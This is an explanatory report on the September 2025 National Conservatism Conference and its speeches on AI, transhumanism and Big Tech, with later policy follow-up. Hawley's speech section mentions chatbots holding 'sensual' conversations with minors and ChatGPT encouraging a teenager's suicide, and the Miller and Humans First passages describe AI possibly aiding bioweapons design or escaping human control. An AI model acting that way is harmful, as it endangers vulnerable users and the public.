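# The National Conservatism Conference of September 2025: program, speakers and sessions on artificial intelligence

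## The conference, its organizers and its speakers

The National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) brings together politicians, writers, donors and activists from the nationalist wing of the right. The Edmund Burke Foundation, a think tank chaired by the Israeli American political theorist Yoram Hazony, organizes it. The fifth American meeting, NatCon 5, ran from 2 to 4 September 2025 at the Westin hotel in downtown Washington, eight months into Donald Trump's second term. Most speakers talked about immigration, foreign policy, religion or the federal government. A smaller group discussed artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them doubted that conservatives could stay in a coalition with the AI industry.

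### What national conservatives believe

The foundation dates from January 2019 and, according to DeSmog's *The Edmund Burke Foundation*, says it aims to strengthen the principles of national conservatism "in Western and other democratic countries". At its first Washington conference, that July, Hazony declared independence from neoconservatism and neoliberalism, as Townhall's *What is National Conservatism?* (2019) reported. Neoconservatives had wanted to use American power to spread democracy abroad, and neoliberals trusted free markets and free trade. The Associated Press' *National conservatism asserts its dominance in Trump’s Washington* describes Hazony's alternative as a political philosophy centered on restoring and preserving national and religious traditions. In practice, its adherents put nation, religion and family ahead of free markets and individual choice.

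*National Conservatism*, which Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues wrote on the foundation's behalf in 2022, sets out ten principles. It calls for independent nations that control their own borders, much tighter immigration, and a public life rooted in Christianity wherever Christians are the majority, with protection for Jews and other religious minorities. It describes the traditional family as the source of society's virtues. It does not mention AI, but it discusses technology and technology companies under two of its principles. The section on free enterprise says the free market "cannot be absolute" and accuses transnational corporations of censoring political speech and spreading pornography. The section on public research calls for a Cold War-style government program, modeled on the moon landing and the Pentagon research agency DARPA, because the drafters saw China overtaking the West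 in fields crucial to defense. The document can therefore support both a case against Big Tech (the largest American technology companies, such as Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft) and a case for a technological race with China. Its signatories include the technology investor Peter Thiel and Rachel Bovard, who attacked the technology industry from the NatCon stage three years later.

Many people on the right reject the creed. Charles Kesler, a scholar at the conservative Claremont Institute, declined to sign it because he wanted a distinctively American conservatism grounded in the principles of the Revolution. Hazony, in *National Conservatism and Its Discontents*, was unpersuaded. Free-market conservatives, including Jeb Bush and Karl Rove, signed a rival statement stressing liberty and individual choice, according to The Hill's *What to watch in the National Conservatism Conference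 that’s shaken the right*.

### Size, setting and purpose

Registrations rose from 688 for Orlando in 2021 to 921 for Miami in 2022, 1,058 for Washington in 2024 and 1,253 for Washington in 2025, according to figures the organizers gave the Washington Examiner for *NatCon 2025 boasts record-breaking registrations in first conference following Trump’s second victory* (2025). That is a rise of 82 percent in four years and 18 percent since the previous meeting. Registrations are a poor guide to attendance at individual speeches, though. The Associated Press found the ballroom half full for one of the most discussed speeches, by Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri, and Billot (2025), writing for UnHerd, saw a sparse crowd for the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon.

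The sessions took place two floors beneath the hotel, a few blocks from the White House, while National Guard troops patrolled the streets above. Think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation and the Claremont Institute had tables in the hallways. Each day included plenaries, which were main-stage speeches to the whole conference, and smaller breakout panels, which ran three at a time.

NatCon passes no resolutions and writes no bills, so it is fair to ask how much its speeches matter. Brad Littlejohn, who staffed a table for the economics think tank American Compass, told Lumetta, in *Beyond Trump*, that the conference was not really a place for developing a substantive policy agenda. He thought it was useful for showing each year which positions a conservative could hold and stay within bounds. Bovard made a larger claim, telling The Hill that an idea could go from the podium to government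 in about five years. In 2021 JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, gave a NatCon speech on universities as "the enemy"; four years later he was vice president and the administration was cracking down on universities. This is only one case, and Vance's rise owed a lot to things other than NatCon, but it explains why reporters treat the program as a preview of policy.

### Who was billed and who spoke

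Hazony told the opening session, "Our friends are in power," and Lumetta reported a record number of speakers from the administration. DeSanto (2025), a student journalist at the University of Michigan, wrote the fullest day-by-day record. *NatCon Day 1* covers Tuesday, *NatCon Day 2* covers Wednesday, and *NatCon Day 3* covers Thursday. *Nationalists consolidate US right* (Weigel, 2025) also describes the dinner speech by Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's civil rights division.

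| Speaker | Position at the time | Slot | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Administration** | | | |
| Tulsi Gabbard | Director of National Intelligence | Plenary, Wednesday | Declassification and the "deep state" |
| Russell Vought | White House budget director | Plenary, Wednesday | Dismantling the federal bureaucracy |
| Jamieson Greer | US Trade Representative | Plenary, Wednesday | Trade policy |
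| Tom Homan | White House border czar | Plenary, Wednesday | Border security and deportations |
| Kelly Loeffler | Head of the Small Business Administration | Plenary, Thursday | Small business |
| Harmeet Dhillon | Assistant attorney general for civil rights | Dinner | Civil rights enforcement against "woke extremists" |
| Sebastian Gorka | Senior director for counterterrorism | Dinner, Thursday | Counterterrorism |
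| Jay Bhattacharya | Director of the National Institutes of Health | Billed, appearance unconfirmed | |
| **Congress** | | | |
| Eric Schmitt | Senator, Missouri | Plenary, Tuesday | American identity |
| Riley Moore | Representative, West Virginia | Plenary, Tuesday | Rebuilding industry |
| Jim Banks | Senator, Indiana | Plenary, Thursday | The American Dream and the working class |
| Josh Hawley | Senator, Missouri | Plenary, Thursday | Transhumanism and AI |
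| **Movement figures** | | | |
| Yoram Hazony | Chairman, Edmund Burke Foundation | Plenary, Tuesday | Unity of the coalition |
| Rachel Bovard | Vice president, Conservative Partnership Institute | Plenary, Tuesday | Trump's successes, transhumanism |
| Kevin Roberts | President, Heritage Foundation | Plenary, Tuesday | The family |
| Steve Bannon | Host of the *War Room* podcast | Plenary, Thursday | China, with attacks on technology billionaires |
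| **Technology** | | | |
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Panel, Tuesday | "The Need for Heroism" |
| Dean Ball | Former White House adviser on AI | Panel, Thursday | "Tech and the Future of the Family" |
| Nate Fischer | Head of the venture firm New Founding | Session unconfirmed | |

Two entries are less certain. The Hill billed Bhattacharya as one of the week's big speakers, but neither the Associated Press nor Weigel mentioned a speech by him. Fischer's name comes from *National Conservatism Conference Promises Debate Amid Unity* (Devlin, 2025), a preview published two days before the opening. It groups him with Sankar as a technologist in Thiel's mold but does not name a session for him.

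The British politician Nigel Farage was due to speak on Tuesday afternoon but missed the conference because of a delayed flight, according to the Washington Examiner's *National conservatives gather in Washington to consolidate movement* (2025). Vance, who according to Lumetta had spoken at every earlier NatCon, did not attend either.

The technology group was small, and its members sat on panels, while Bovard, Hawley and Bannon, who all criticized the industry, spoke on the main stage. Sankar's company, Palantir, sells data-analysis software, much of it to governments. Ball had advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on AI. He has since joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as head of strategic futures, according to Furman University.

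### The tech right and the populists

Before the conference opened, its organizers were talking about a split over technology between the tech right and the populists. The tech right consists of investors, founders and writers who favor rapid technological progress, many of whom backed Trump in 2024. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks are standard examples. The populists put workers and social conservatism first and distrust large technology companies. The Washington Post, in a list of Trump's factions reprinted by The Hill, put Bannon and Vance among the populists.

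Anna Wellisz, the foundation's president, described the disagreement to The Hill as a matter of temperament as much as doctrine. She said some conservatives were "bright-eyed" about AI, while others worried about surveillance and the effects on families and children. Devlin called the camps the Bannon wing and the Thiel wing, after their best-known members, and attributed the tension between them to the competing interests of technology and the working class. Bannon had warned for months on his podcast about the influence of Silicon Valley "oligarchs" on the administration, with Elon Musk as his main target.

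Will Chamberlain, the foundation's vice president for external affairs, explained the coalition to Devlin by citing an old speech in which Thiel compared NatCon to the Rebel Alliance in *Star Wars*, people who disagree with each other but share an enemy, in this case the liberal establishment. Chamberlain added that Bannon and Thiel had both supported Trump since 2016 and both saw him as the person who would deliver their goals, even where those goals were "in complete opposition". Bovard traced the alliance to a shared early insight that the people running the country had lost touch with the people they governed. But she was less sure that the alliance would last, because "we value different things at our core".

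Chamberlain worked for the foundation and Bovard sat on its board, so both had reason to present the movement as broad and united. Bovard was about to give one of the week's harshest speeches against the tech right. Bannon, the populist whom the organizers counted as one wing of their movement, rejected this account. He told Billot during the conference that national conservatism "doesn't stand for anything" and that he had never met anyone who called himself a national conservative. He viewed the movement from outside, as a vehicle for old-style hawks who wanted to tame the populists.

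The organizers had listed Thiel, the other wing's figurehead, as a speaker. His name was still on the list in early August, when Devlin contacted his team and learned that he would not speak. Devlin reported no reason. Musk, who had by then fallen out with Trump, was never listed. The week's debate about technology took place without the two men most people would have named as the tech right's leaders, which makes the conference weak evidence of how that faction would argue its own case.

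Critics of the tech right at NatCon concentrated on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, aging and death. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) describes it as the idea that technology should be integrated with the human body to produce an enhanced human being. DeSanto quoted a looser dictionary definition, the belief that humanity can evolve beyond its present physical and mental limits, especially through science. Someone who hopes that medicine will greatly extend life might fit the looser definition but want nothing to do with brain implants, so the charge of transhumanism can cover people who would reject the label.

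In arguments about where AI is heading, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any mental task a capable person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than any human.

### The rest of the program

The most open quarrel of the week was over Israel. On Tuesday afternoon Max Abrahms, a political scientist at Northeastern University, defended Trump's summer airstrikes on Iran against Curt Mills of *The American Conservative*, who asked why Israel's wars should be America's. The Daily Signal described the room as packed. Hazony had warned in his opening speech that the online right's hostility to Israel and to Jews could break the coalition. A Wednesday panel on "The Trump Doctrine" returned to the Iran strikes.

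Speakers disagreed far less about immigration. Homan promoted the deportation campaign, two breakout sessions covered immigration law and border security, and Schmitt criticized some legal immigration as well as illegal entry. Vought told the conference that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, "shouldn't exist". At a public session on Wednesday night, speakers argued for overturning *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. Other panels covered Islamism, the courts, universities, industrial policy, energy and the Bible.

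AI was a secondary theme of the conference, though it had some prominent slots. Of the eight main-stage speeches that DeSanto summarized for Thursday, only Hawley's was mainly about transhumanism and technology, though Bannon also criticized what he calls "broligarchs" in his. Two of that day's six panels had "tech" in their titles. Reporters differed on how important the theme was. Weigel called Israel the largest source of disagreement and listed Bovard's warning about Silicon Valley among "other worries", whereas The Daily Signal put the attack on the tech right first among its six takeaways.

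Attendees interested in AI also had to choose between concurrent sessions. On Tuesday, "AI and the American Soul" ran at the same time as panels on Islamism and on the president's fight with the courts. Sankar's panel on heroism coincided with the Israel debate, and on Thursday "Tech and the Future of the Family" was held at the same time as panels on energy security and conservative publishing. DeSanto and his fellow students went to the courts panel on Tuesday and the energy panel on Thursday.

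## The speeches on transhumanism, AI and Big Tech

Rachel Bovard, Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon all said on the main stage that Silicon Valley should not steer the country, but they gave different reasons, and only Hawley proposed a list of laws.

### Rachel Bovard: no transhuman conservatives

Most of Bovard's speech, which The Federalist published in adapted form as *How To Stop MAGA From Getting Corrupted By Its Own Success* (2025), was about coalitions. She told the audience that conservatives had won the Cold War and then lost control of their own movement. Within months, she said, a Republican president had declared a "New World Order", gone to war in the Middle East and signed the North American Free Trade Agreement. She blamed the allies conservatives had taken on under "fusionism", the Cold War partnership of free-market, religious and anticommunist conservatives. In her account,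 Wall Street, neoconservatives and corporate libertarians had started as junior partners and ended up in charge. She feared that the tech right would take over the movement in the same way.

She expected disputes over drones, reproductive technology, commercial mass surveillance and AI, and called AI the most pressing. But she used her harshest language for transhumanism, which she called "an existential threat to human dignity". Her religious objection was that every person bears the image of God, and that the serpent in Genesis had already promised Eve that humans could be "as gods". She also predicted that people would use the technology to eliminate children with Down syndrome or flat feet and, in time, children with the wrong hair or eye color, to end the lives of old people who had become a burden, and to manufacture embryos to suit the rich. Conservatism is about human dignity, she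 said, so "by definition, there is no such thing as a trans-human conservative".

The conclusion depends on what counts as transhumanism. Bovard defined it as the belief that technology can enhance human capacities beyond their current limits. Someone who would welcome a drug that slowed aging can hold that belief without thinking that disabled children or the elderly lack dignity. Bovard needed to show that enhancement leads to eugenics in order to exclude that person from conservatism, but she mostly asserted it. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* makes a similar complaint that the word covers both the longevity routines of the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and technological growth in general.

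The same essay mocks Bovard for calling transhumanism both boring and a threat from hell. Calling it boring makes more sense as a message to the younger tech right. She conceded that techno-optimists "are cool" and offer the right some "intellectual swagger", and she wanted to make them less glamorous. The Daily Signal recorded a joke, missing from the published text, in which she advised "young, very online Tech Right men" tempted by gene-edited babies to throw away their phones and talk to more girls.

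She endorsed AI research and the use of AI in data analysis, health care and transportation, and did not ask for a halt. She wanted America to stay ahead of its adversaries and praised the administration's policy. Her one firm condition was that civil liberties be protected, so that defense contractors would not "blow away the Fourth Amendment". She also did not want to expel engineers from the coalition. "Politics is about addition," she said, but she reminded the audience whose coalition it was and described such alliances as short-term.

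### Josh Hawley: the common man against the machine

Hawley began his Thursday morning speech with the epic of Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who searches for a plant that restores youth, finds it and loses it to a serpent. He took the story to mean that human dignity goes together with frailty and death. He said the "tech barons of Silicon Valley" had resumed the king's quest. They stood to make enormous sums from AI, but he did not think money explained their "religious fervor". He attributed it to transhumanism, which he traced to Julian Huxley, the British biologist and eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that humanity was about to transcend itself.

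Hawley said that America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. He argued that transhumanists reject that worth and AI threatens that liberty, so "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

Hawley relied mainly on Huxley in the first half of his speech. Huxley had written that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings" and that society should aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity". Hawley read both lines as a program for an elite. He argued that today's transhumanists would likewise keep their expensive treatments to themselves, and that their utopia had no place for people who live by physical labor, such as farmers and construction workers. He said their disdain for human weakness was really disdain for ordinary people, and that it came from a wish to rule them forever.

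This is weak evidence about anyone alive today. Hawley quoted no current executive expressing contempt for workers, and Huxley's essay only partly supports Hawley's reading, since it also says the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". The American Conservative calls transhumanism a fringe notion whose importance conservatives exaggerate, and suggests that Hawley needed a frightening enemy to win support for a union-friendly populism. The first point is fair, but the second is a guess about his motive and doesn't rebut his argument.

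Hawley began the second half of his speech by saying that every "so-called innovation" of the past two decades had transferred power from the public to the technology companies. He cited smartphones that addict children, platforms that record every click, and algorithms that sell people's attention. In *Luddite's lament*, Pethokoukis (2025) replied by quoting a 2019 newspaper article in which Hawley had complained that innovation no longer meant anything grand, and had called for a return to dreams of curing diseases and reaching the stars. Since then, Pethokoukis wrote, American technologists had restored the country's spacefaring capabilities, developed a pandemic vaccine and released AI models that might help with everything on Hawley's list. These examples are a good answer to Hawley's claim about "every" innovation, but they don't settle whether AI will concentrate power, because a technology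 can cure diseases and still make its owners far more powerful than everyone else.

Hawley then turned to jobs. He said a chief executive had recently predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be gone in five years. He did not name the executive, but the forecast matches a warning that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave in May 2025. The prepared text reads "could be gone", whereas the Washington Examiner's *Concerns abound that Trump’s AI push will magnify labor market woes* quotes Hawley as saying that the jobs "will be gone". Hawley added that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", along with taxi, delivery and Uber drivers. Jobs in factories, fast food, banks and customer service would follow. He offered no evidence that the losses would come so quickly. He predicted that this would lead to a caste system in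 which genetically modified "perfect" humans would rule over "imperfect" ones.

Part of Hawley's case for regulation was harm to children. He cited internal Meta documents that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors, and said ChatGPT had encouraged a troubled teenager to commit suicide. The details fit the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents later told their story to Hawley's Senate subcommittee.

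Hawley said that a different future was possible, and asked for four groups of measures:

1. Guarantee every American the right to pursue a vocation and reserve most jobs for humans. Only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents.
2. Create property rights in specific forms of data, make companies that use the data legally liable, and fully repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post.
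3. Require companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine. Have the government inspect all frontier (most advanced) AI systems. Enforce technical standards against inappropriate or harmful chatbot interactions with minors, and think seriously about age verification for chatbots and agents.
4. Let states regulate AI while Congress prepares its own laws. A proposed ten-year ban on state regulation had died on the Senate floor that summer, and Hawley wanted it to stay dead.

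Critics mostly objected to the first group. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that human drivers are dangerous. More than 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and human error contributes to at least 90 percent of crashes. By March 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 71 million miles without a human driver and, according to its data, had at least 78 percent fewer accidents in every category examined. Cato projected that the same reduction nationwide would save more than 30,000 lives a year. That assumes Waymo's record would hold on every kind of road and for every vehicle, including the long-haul trucks Hawley was worried about. But even if driverless vehicles saved only a fraction of that number, losing that benefit would be a serious drawback of his rule, and he did not mention it. His own party's administration was already moving the other way. On the day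 of the speech, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced plans to update safety standards with autonomous vehicles in mind.

Human Progress answered the jobs argument with historical precedents. A British law of 1865, backed by the horse-carriage and rail lobbies, limited self-propelled vehicles to 2 miles per hour in towns and required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of them. American cities required elevator operators for decades after automatic elevators had become safer and cheaper. These cases show how easily a safety rule can turn into protection for an established trade. They are less relevant to Hawley's main fear that many occupations would disappear at once, leaving displaced workers with no other occupation to move into.

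The American Conservative argued against Hawley from premises that a NatCon audience shares. It argued that America would need fewer immigrants if robots picked fruit and AI did the coding now assigned to foreign workers on H-1B visas. It added that unions, which Hawley courts, oppose automation and have backed amnesty for illegal immigrants, and that China would develop AI without his restrictions and pull ahead. The immigration point is awkward for Hawley, whose speech did not answer it. The point about China bears more on his proposals for AI developers than on a rule about who may drive trucks. The essay, otherwise critical, approves of his ideas on data and child protection.

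### Does transhumanism explain what AI does to workers?

Hawley connected the two halves of his speech by claiming that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". That phrase undermines his argument, because if AI harms workers whatever its makers believe, their beliefs don't cause the harm. A trucking firm can lay off just as many drivers whether its owner is a churchgoer or a transhumanist. What happens to the drivers depends on what the software can do, how much it costs, who owns it and what the law allows.

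So Hawley's conclusion does not follow, although a weaker one might. Executives who regard human labor as obsolete could choose to build products that replace workers instead of products that help them. To support that, he would have needed evidence about decisions inside the companies, and he gave none. The genetic caste does not follow from his account of job losses either, because gene editing is a separate technology.

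In WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, who admired the speech, distinguished between denouncing an ideology, as Hawley did, and denouncing the technology. Hawley's requests are consistent with that distinction. None would restrict gene editing, brain implants or life-extension research, and all would apply equally to a company with no transhumanists in it. His case on jobs, data and children doesn't depend on Huxley, and it would have been stronger if he had spent that time on evidence about the labor market.

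### Steve Bannon: who decides

Nguyen reported in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that Bannon, in his closing remarks, granted that AI "could have tremendous upsides" but called it a "bottomless pit" with a downside that nobody understood or could articulate. He said the last thing he wanted was for people in Silicon Valley to make the decision for Americans. He also made a jibe about autism and questioned their loyalty, since some of them talked of belonging to a network and "not really a country", and the crowd applauded.

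This was one part of a speech mostly about China. The Washington Examiner's *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations to Trump at NatCon conference* lists his advice to the president: stop Iranian oil from reaching China, send Chinese nationals home, refuse the technology companies an "AI amnesty", and hold firm on tariffs. By amnesty he meant the freedom from constraint that he accused the companies of seeking, and he compared it to Section 230. Bannon was as hawkish on China as anyone at the conference, but he rejected light regulation, which many of its supporters defend by saying that America must move fast to beat China.

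His objection is harder to answer than Hawley's, because someone can accept every figure about road safety and medical progress and still deny that a few companies should decide how much risk the country takes. In an interview with Blaze Media he reduced the issue to "Who decides what direction we go?" But his own answer at NatCon, "the American people," was vague. It could mean Congress, the states, a regulator or Trump, and these had already disagreed about AI. It was also unclear how anyone should weigh a danger that he said nobody could describe.

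### Censorship, the older complaint

The comparison with Section 230 drew on a grievance that long predated ChatGPT. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Nguyen that the right's hostility went back to a feeling that technology companies were colluding to silence conservatives, which he thought had been accurate for a long time. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst quoted in the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, said that some Republicans were still angry that platforms had banned Trump, and that a growing number of conservatives who were "fundamentally suspicious" of technological innovation itself had joined them. Bovard and Hawley addressed the concerns of the second group, and on Wednesday Mike Benz and Jay Bhattacharya addressed those of the first.

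Benz runs the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what he regards as government-directed censorship. He had already linked AI to censorship at an earlier NatCon, where, according to NewsBusters, he said the military had spent tens of millions of dollars on natural language processing, software that analyzes text, to detect Islamic State recruiters on Twitter. He claimed the government then used such tools to suppress entire "narratives" online. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, followed him on stage in 2025 and said he had ended by talking about threats to American freedoms from policies and agreements under discussion in multinational organizations (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Remarks at the National Conservatism Conference*).

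Type Investigations (2026) treats the theory that Benz promotes as part of a web of conspiratorial ideas. Believers in the theory hold that agencies, academics, civil society groups and platforms have together suppressed conservative speech under the pretext of fighting disinformation. Evidence that officials pressed platforms to remove posts does not establish the much larger claim that all these bodies ran a single system.

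Some accounts of the conference leave out Bhattacharya, but UnHerd (2025) reported his speech in detail. In 2020 he had co-written the Great Barrington Declaration, which argued for shielding older people from Covid while schools and workplaces stayed open. He said that Google then delisted the document and Twitter put him on a blacklist because "the government forced them to do it". He and others sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because it found no evidence that government orders had targeted him directly, so he lacked standing, the right to bring the suit. He argued that officials could therefore pressure companies to suppress a category of ideas and no individual could take them to court. He called the First Amendment a "dead letter" and asked for a law that would give citizens standing in such cases.

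"Dead letter" is too strong for a ruling about who may sue, but the gap he described is real. Bhattacharya's law would restrain officials who pressure companies, while Hawley and Bannon wanted the government to have more power over the companies. A conservative could support both, but a federal office with authority over AI models would give officials a new way to apply the kind of pressure Bhattacharya complained about, and nobody reported the speakers addressing that.

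### What Hawley and Bannon did next

Hawley's fourth request suffered a setback in December 2025, when Trump signed an order seeking to limit states' restrictions on AI (Fortune, 2025).

In Congress, Hawley turned much of the NatCon list into bills. In *Hawley Op-Ed*, a June article for The Free Press, Hawley (2026) promoted the GUARD Act, which could impose criminal penalties on a company if its product made sexual advances to minors or encouraged them to hurt themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee had passed it 22–0 in April, but it was still waiting for a floor vote. His office listed other bills on AI-related job losses, personal data and the evaluation of AI risks. The article does not mention transhumanism. Hawley now called AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" and accepted that automation in some fields might open up work in others, but insisted this was "cold comfort"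 to people losing jobs today.

Hawley also narrowed the rule about driving. In June he told the truckers' union that he backed a law to stop self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). That month he also told a gala audience that Republicans must choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026).

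In May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a letter to the president organized by Humans First, a conservative group whose slogan is that technology should serve people and "not replace them". The signers also included the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, according to Axios. They asked for mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems before release. They compared such systems to nuclear technology and aviation, and warned that the most powerful models could, or soon would, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

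The letter went further than Hawley had at NatCon. He had asked for inspection, which lets the government know what a company is building, while the letter asked for required approval, which lets the government stop it. The letter also put its signers at odds with the White House, where the prevailing view was that America would win the AI race with light rules and few state laws. Even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval.

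By September 2026 Bannon and Hawley were working openly with the left. Bannon appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders at a Washington conference on AI (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders had also forecast job losses. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee minority staff, warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also introduced a bill with another Democrat, Chris Murphy, to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators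 debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

In November 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, Hawley urged his Senate colleagues to act in the six weeks before they lost their majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that his plans included a temporary halt to data centers, which he had not asked for at NatCon. The Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced a moratorium bill in the House.

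## The panels on AI, heroism and the family

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went further than Hawley or Bannon in a breakout session on Tuesday, asking governments to end the AI companies' most ambitious work. Later that day he confronted Palantir's Shyam Sankar from the audience at another panel. On Thursday Dean Ball and Michael Toscano, who directs a technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, gave sharply different accounts of what AI would mean for families.

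### AI and the American Soul

This was Miller's first NatCon, but he told the audience he had followed AI for 35 years, since working on neural networks and robots as a young researcher. The following week he published his text, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025), on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He called artificial superintelligence (ASI) "a false god" and argued that it would destroy what his audience most valued, discussing human survival, education, work, marriage and religion in turn.

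On survival, he said that engineers train a modern AI model on more than 40 trillion fragments of text rather than writing it line by line, so they cannot debug it like ordinary software. Training produces over a trillion numerical settings, which would take a person about 130,000 years to read aloud. He said nobody knew how to make such a system serve human interests, and he put the chance that ASI would wipe out humanity at well over 50 percent. Because he had found many people "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived.

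Miller began his argument about work with immigration. He said that officials who wanted to keep foreigners out were letting "alien intelligences" multiply in American data centers, and that these would take people's jobs and never assimilate. Economists usually reply that new technology creates new jobs. Miller answered that AGI could by definition learn those jobs too, and faster than a laid-off worker could retrain. Hawley had predicted mass job losses without this step, which gives a reason why displaced workers might not find new work. The argument is strong if machines become as capable and as cheap as Miller assumed. He did not consider that customers might still prefer a human nurse or teacher, or that people might keep jobs they could do more cheaply than machines.

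Miller said the companies planned to automate all labor and then pay for a universal welfare state through their taxes. He put the bill at $20 trillion a year, which is close to $60,000 for every American, and asked how long the companies would keep paying it. He said husbands would no longer be breadwinners and every child would become "a ward of the state". His question about payment is a good one, since people without jobs would have little leverage over the companies supporting them. But he also said every AI chief executive was relying on this plan, and for that he offered little evidence beyond a phrase he attributed to Elon Musk.

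He covered education, marriage and religion more quickly. He said students used AI to cheat in every class, so he had gone back to paper-and-pencil tests. He expected AI tutors to teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area, and AI girlfriends and boyfriends to make human partners seem unworthy of attention. He said he advised Keeper, a matchmaking start-up that uses AI, and did not object to systems built for a single task. On religion, he said AI developers were mostly atheists who hoped to summon a "sand-god", a reference to the sand from which silicon chips are made.

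The harms of cheating and AI companions come from chatbots that people were already using in 2025, which a ban on ASI would leave in place. Schools and parents would need other rules, such as the limits on children's access that speakers discussed on Thursday.

Miller asked for regulations and treaties to shut down all ASI development worldwide. He also wanted a campaign to stigmatize anyone trying to build it, and called for treating developers as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith". Miller's language was religious and very hostile, but the means he named were laws, treaties and ostracism, so Nguyen overstated it in describing this as a call for "a literal holy war".

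### Expert opinion and the race with China

Miller told the audience that "the more you know about AI", the higher your estimate of the chance that ASI dooms humanity. He said most AI safety experts put that chance at at least 20 percent.

Forum readers challenged him on this. One pointed out that many people at Google, Meta and many start-ups understood AI well enough to build it and evidently did not expect it to kill them. Miller then narrowed his claim to knowledge of AI risks and AI safety. He added that company employees had strong incentives not to learn much about those subjects, because doing so would trouble their consciences and threaten their salaries. The reader still disagreed, arguing that someone who has never thought about the danger can only become more worried, but that this did not show what happens to people who already know the arguments. People who are already frightened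 are also more likely to study the subject, so the worry may come before the knowledge.

The reader made the stronger argument. AI safety researchers chose their field partly because they thought AI was dangerous, so their average estimate cannot show what an impartial person would conclude after studying the evidence. But dropping the claim would have barely weakened Miller's case. A much smaller chance of extinction would still be a serious reason to stop, and he could have argued for his own estimate directly.

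His answer on China matters more, because a worldwide halt depends on it. Many people argue that China will build ASI if America does not. Miller replied that the two countries were "racing off a cliff" rather than toward a prize, because an American ASI would ruin America and a Chinese one would take power from the Communist Party. He said that once both governments understood this, they could easily agree to stop, and neither would be tempted to cheat.

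This works if both governments are nearly certain that ASI would ruin its builder. If they are less certain, they will again be tempted to build it. Suppose a government thinks that a ruinous ASI would cost it nine times as much as a controllable one would gain it. Even if its rival has stopped, building looks worthwhile on average whenever the government puts the chance of ruin below one in ten. It has even less reason to hold back if it expects its rival to build anyway, because a runaway system built abroad could destroy it despite its own restraint. So each government has to believe that ASI would ruin its builder, and trust that the other believes this and will go on believing it. Otherwise they would need inspections good enough to catch a secret project, and Miller's talk did not say how those would work.

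The administration did not believe it in 2025. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, aimed at "global dominance" in AI. Miller said only one thing about Beijing, that Xi Jinping could "maybe" be persuaded. A treaty would also be awkward to ask of national conservatives, who value national independence and distrust international bodies. One forum reader doubted that people who wanted America out of the United Nations would ever support joint controls on computing power with China.

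### How the AI safety forums took it

Miller had hoped to show AI safety advocates, most of whom he considered to be on the left, how to win conservative allies. He thought the talk had gone well, and reported many good questions and an interview with Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room*. People on the forums were more suspicious, including some who shared his aim.

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, had expected to applaud an attempt to reach conservatives in their own language, but he thought much of the talk demonized everyone connected with AI, including many people who work on making it safe. Miller had named "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, among the groups that supposedly worshipped ASI. Sotala feared that sympathetic listeners would now discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller replied that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that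 we have". He saw no prospect that technical safety research would slow the industry, and said the companies often used it to look responsible.

Sotala had found a real inconsistency. Miller relied on safety experts for a frightening probability, then told the same audience that the community many of those experts belong to had joined a cult.

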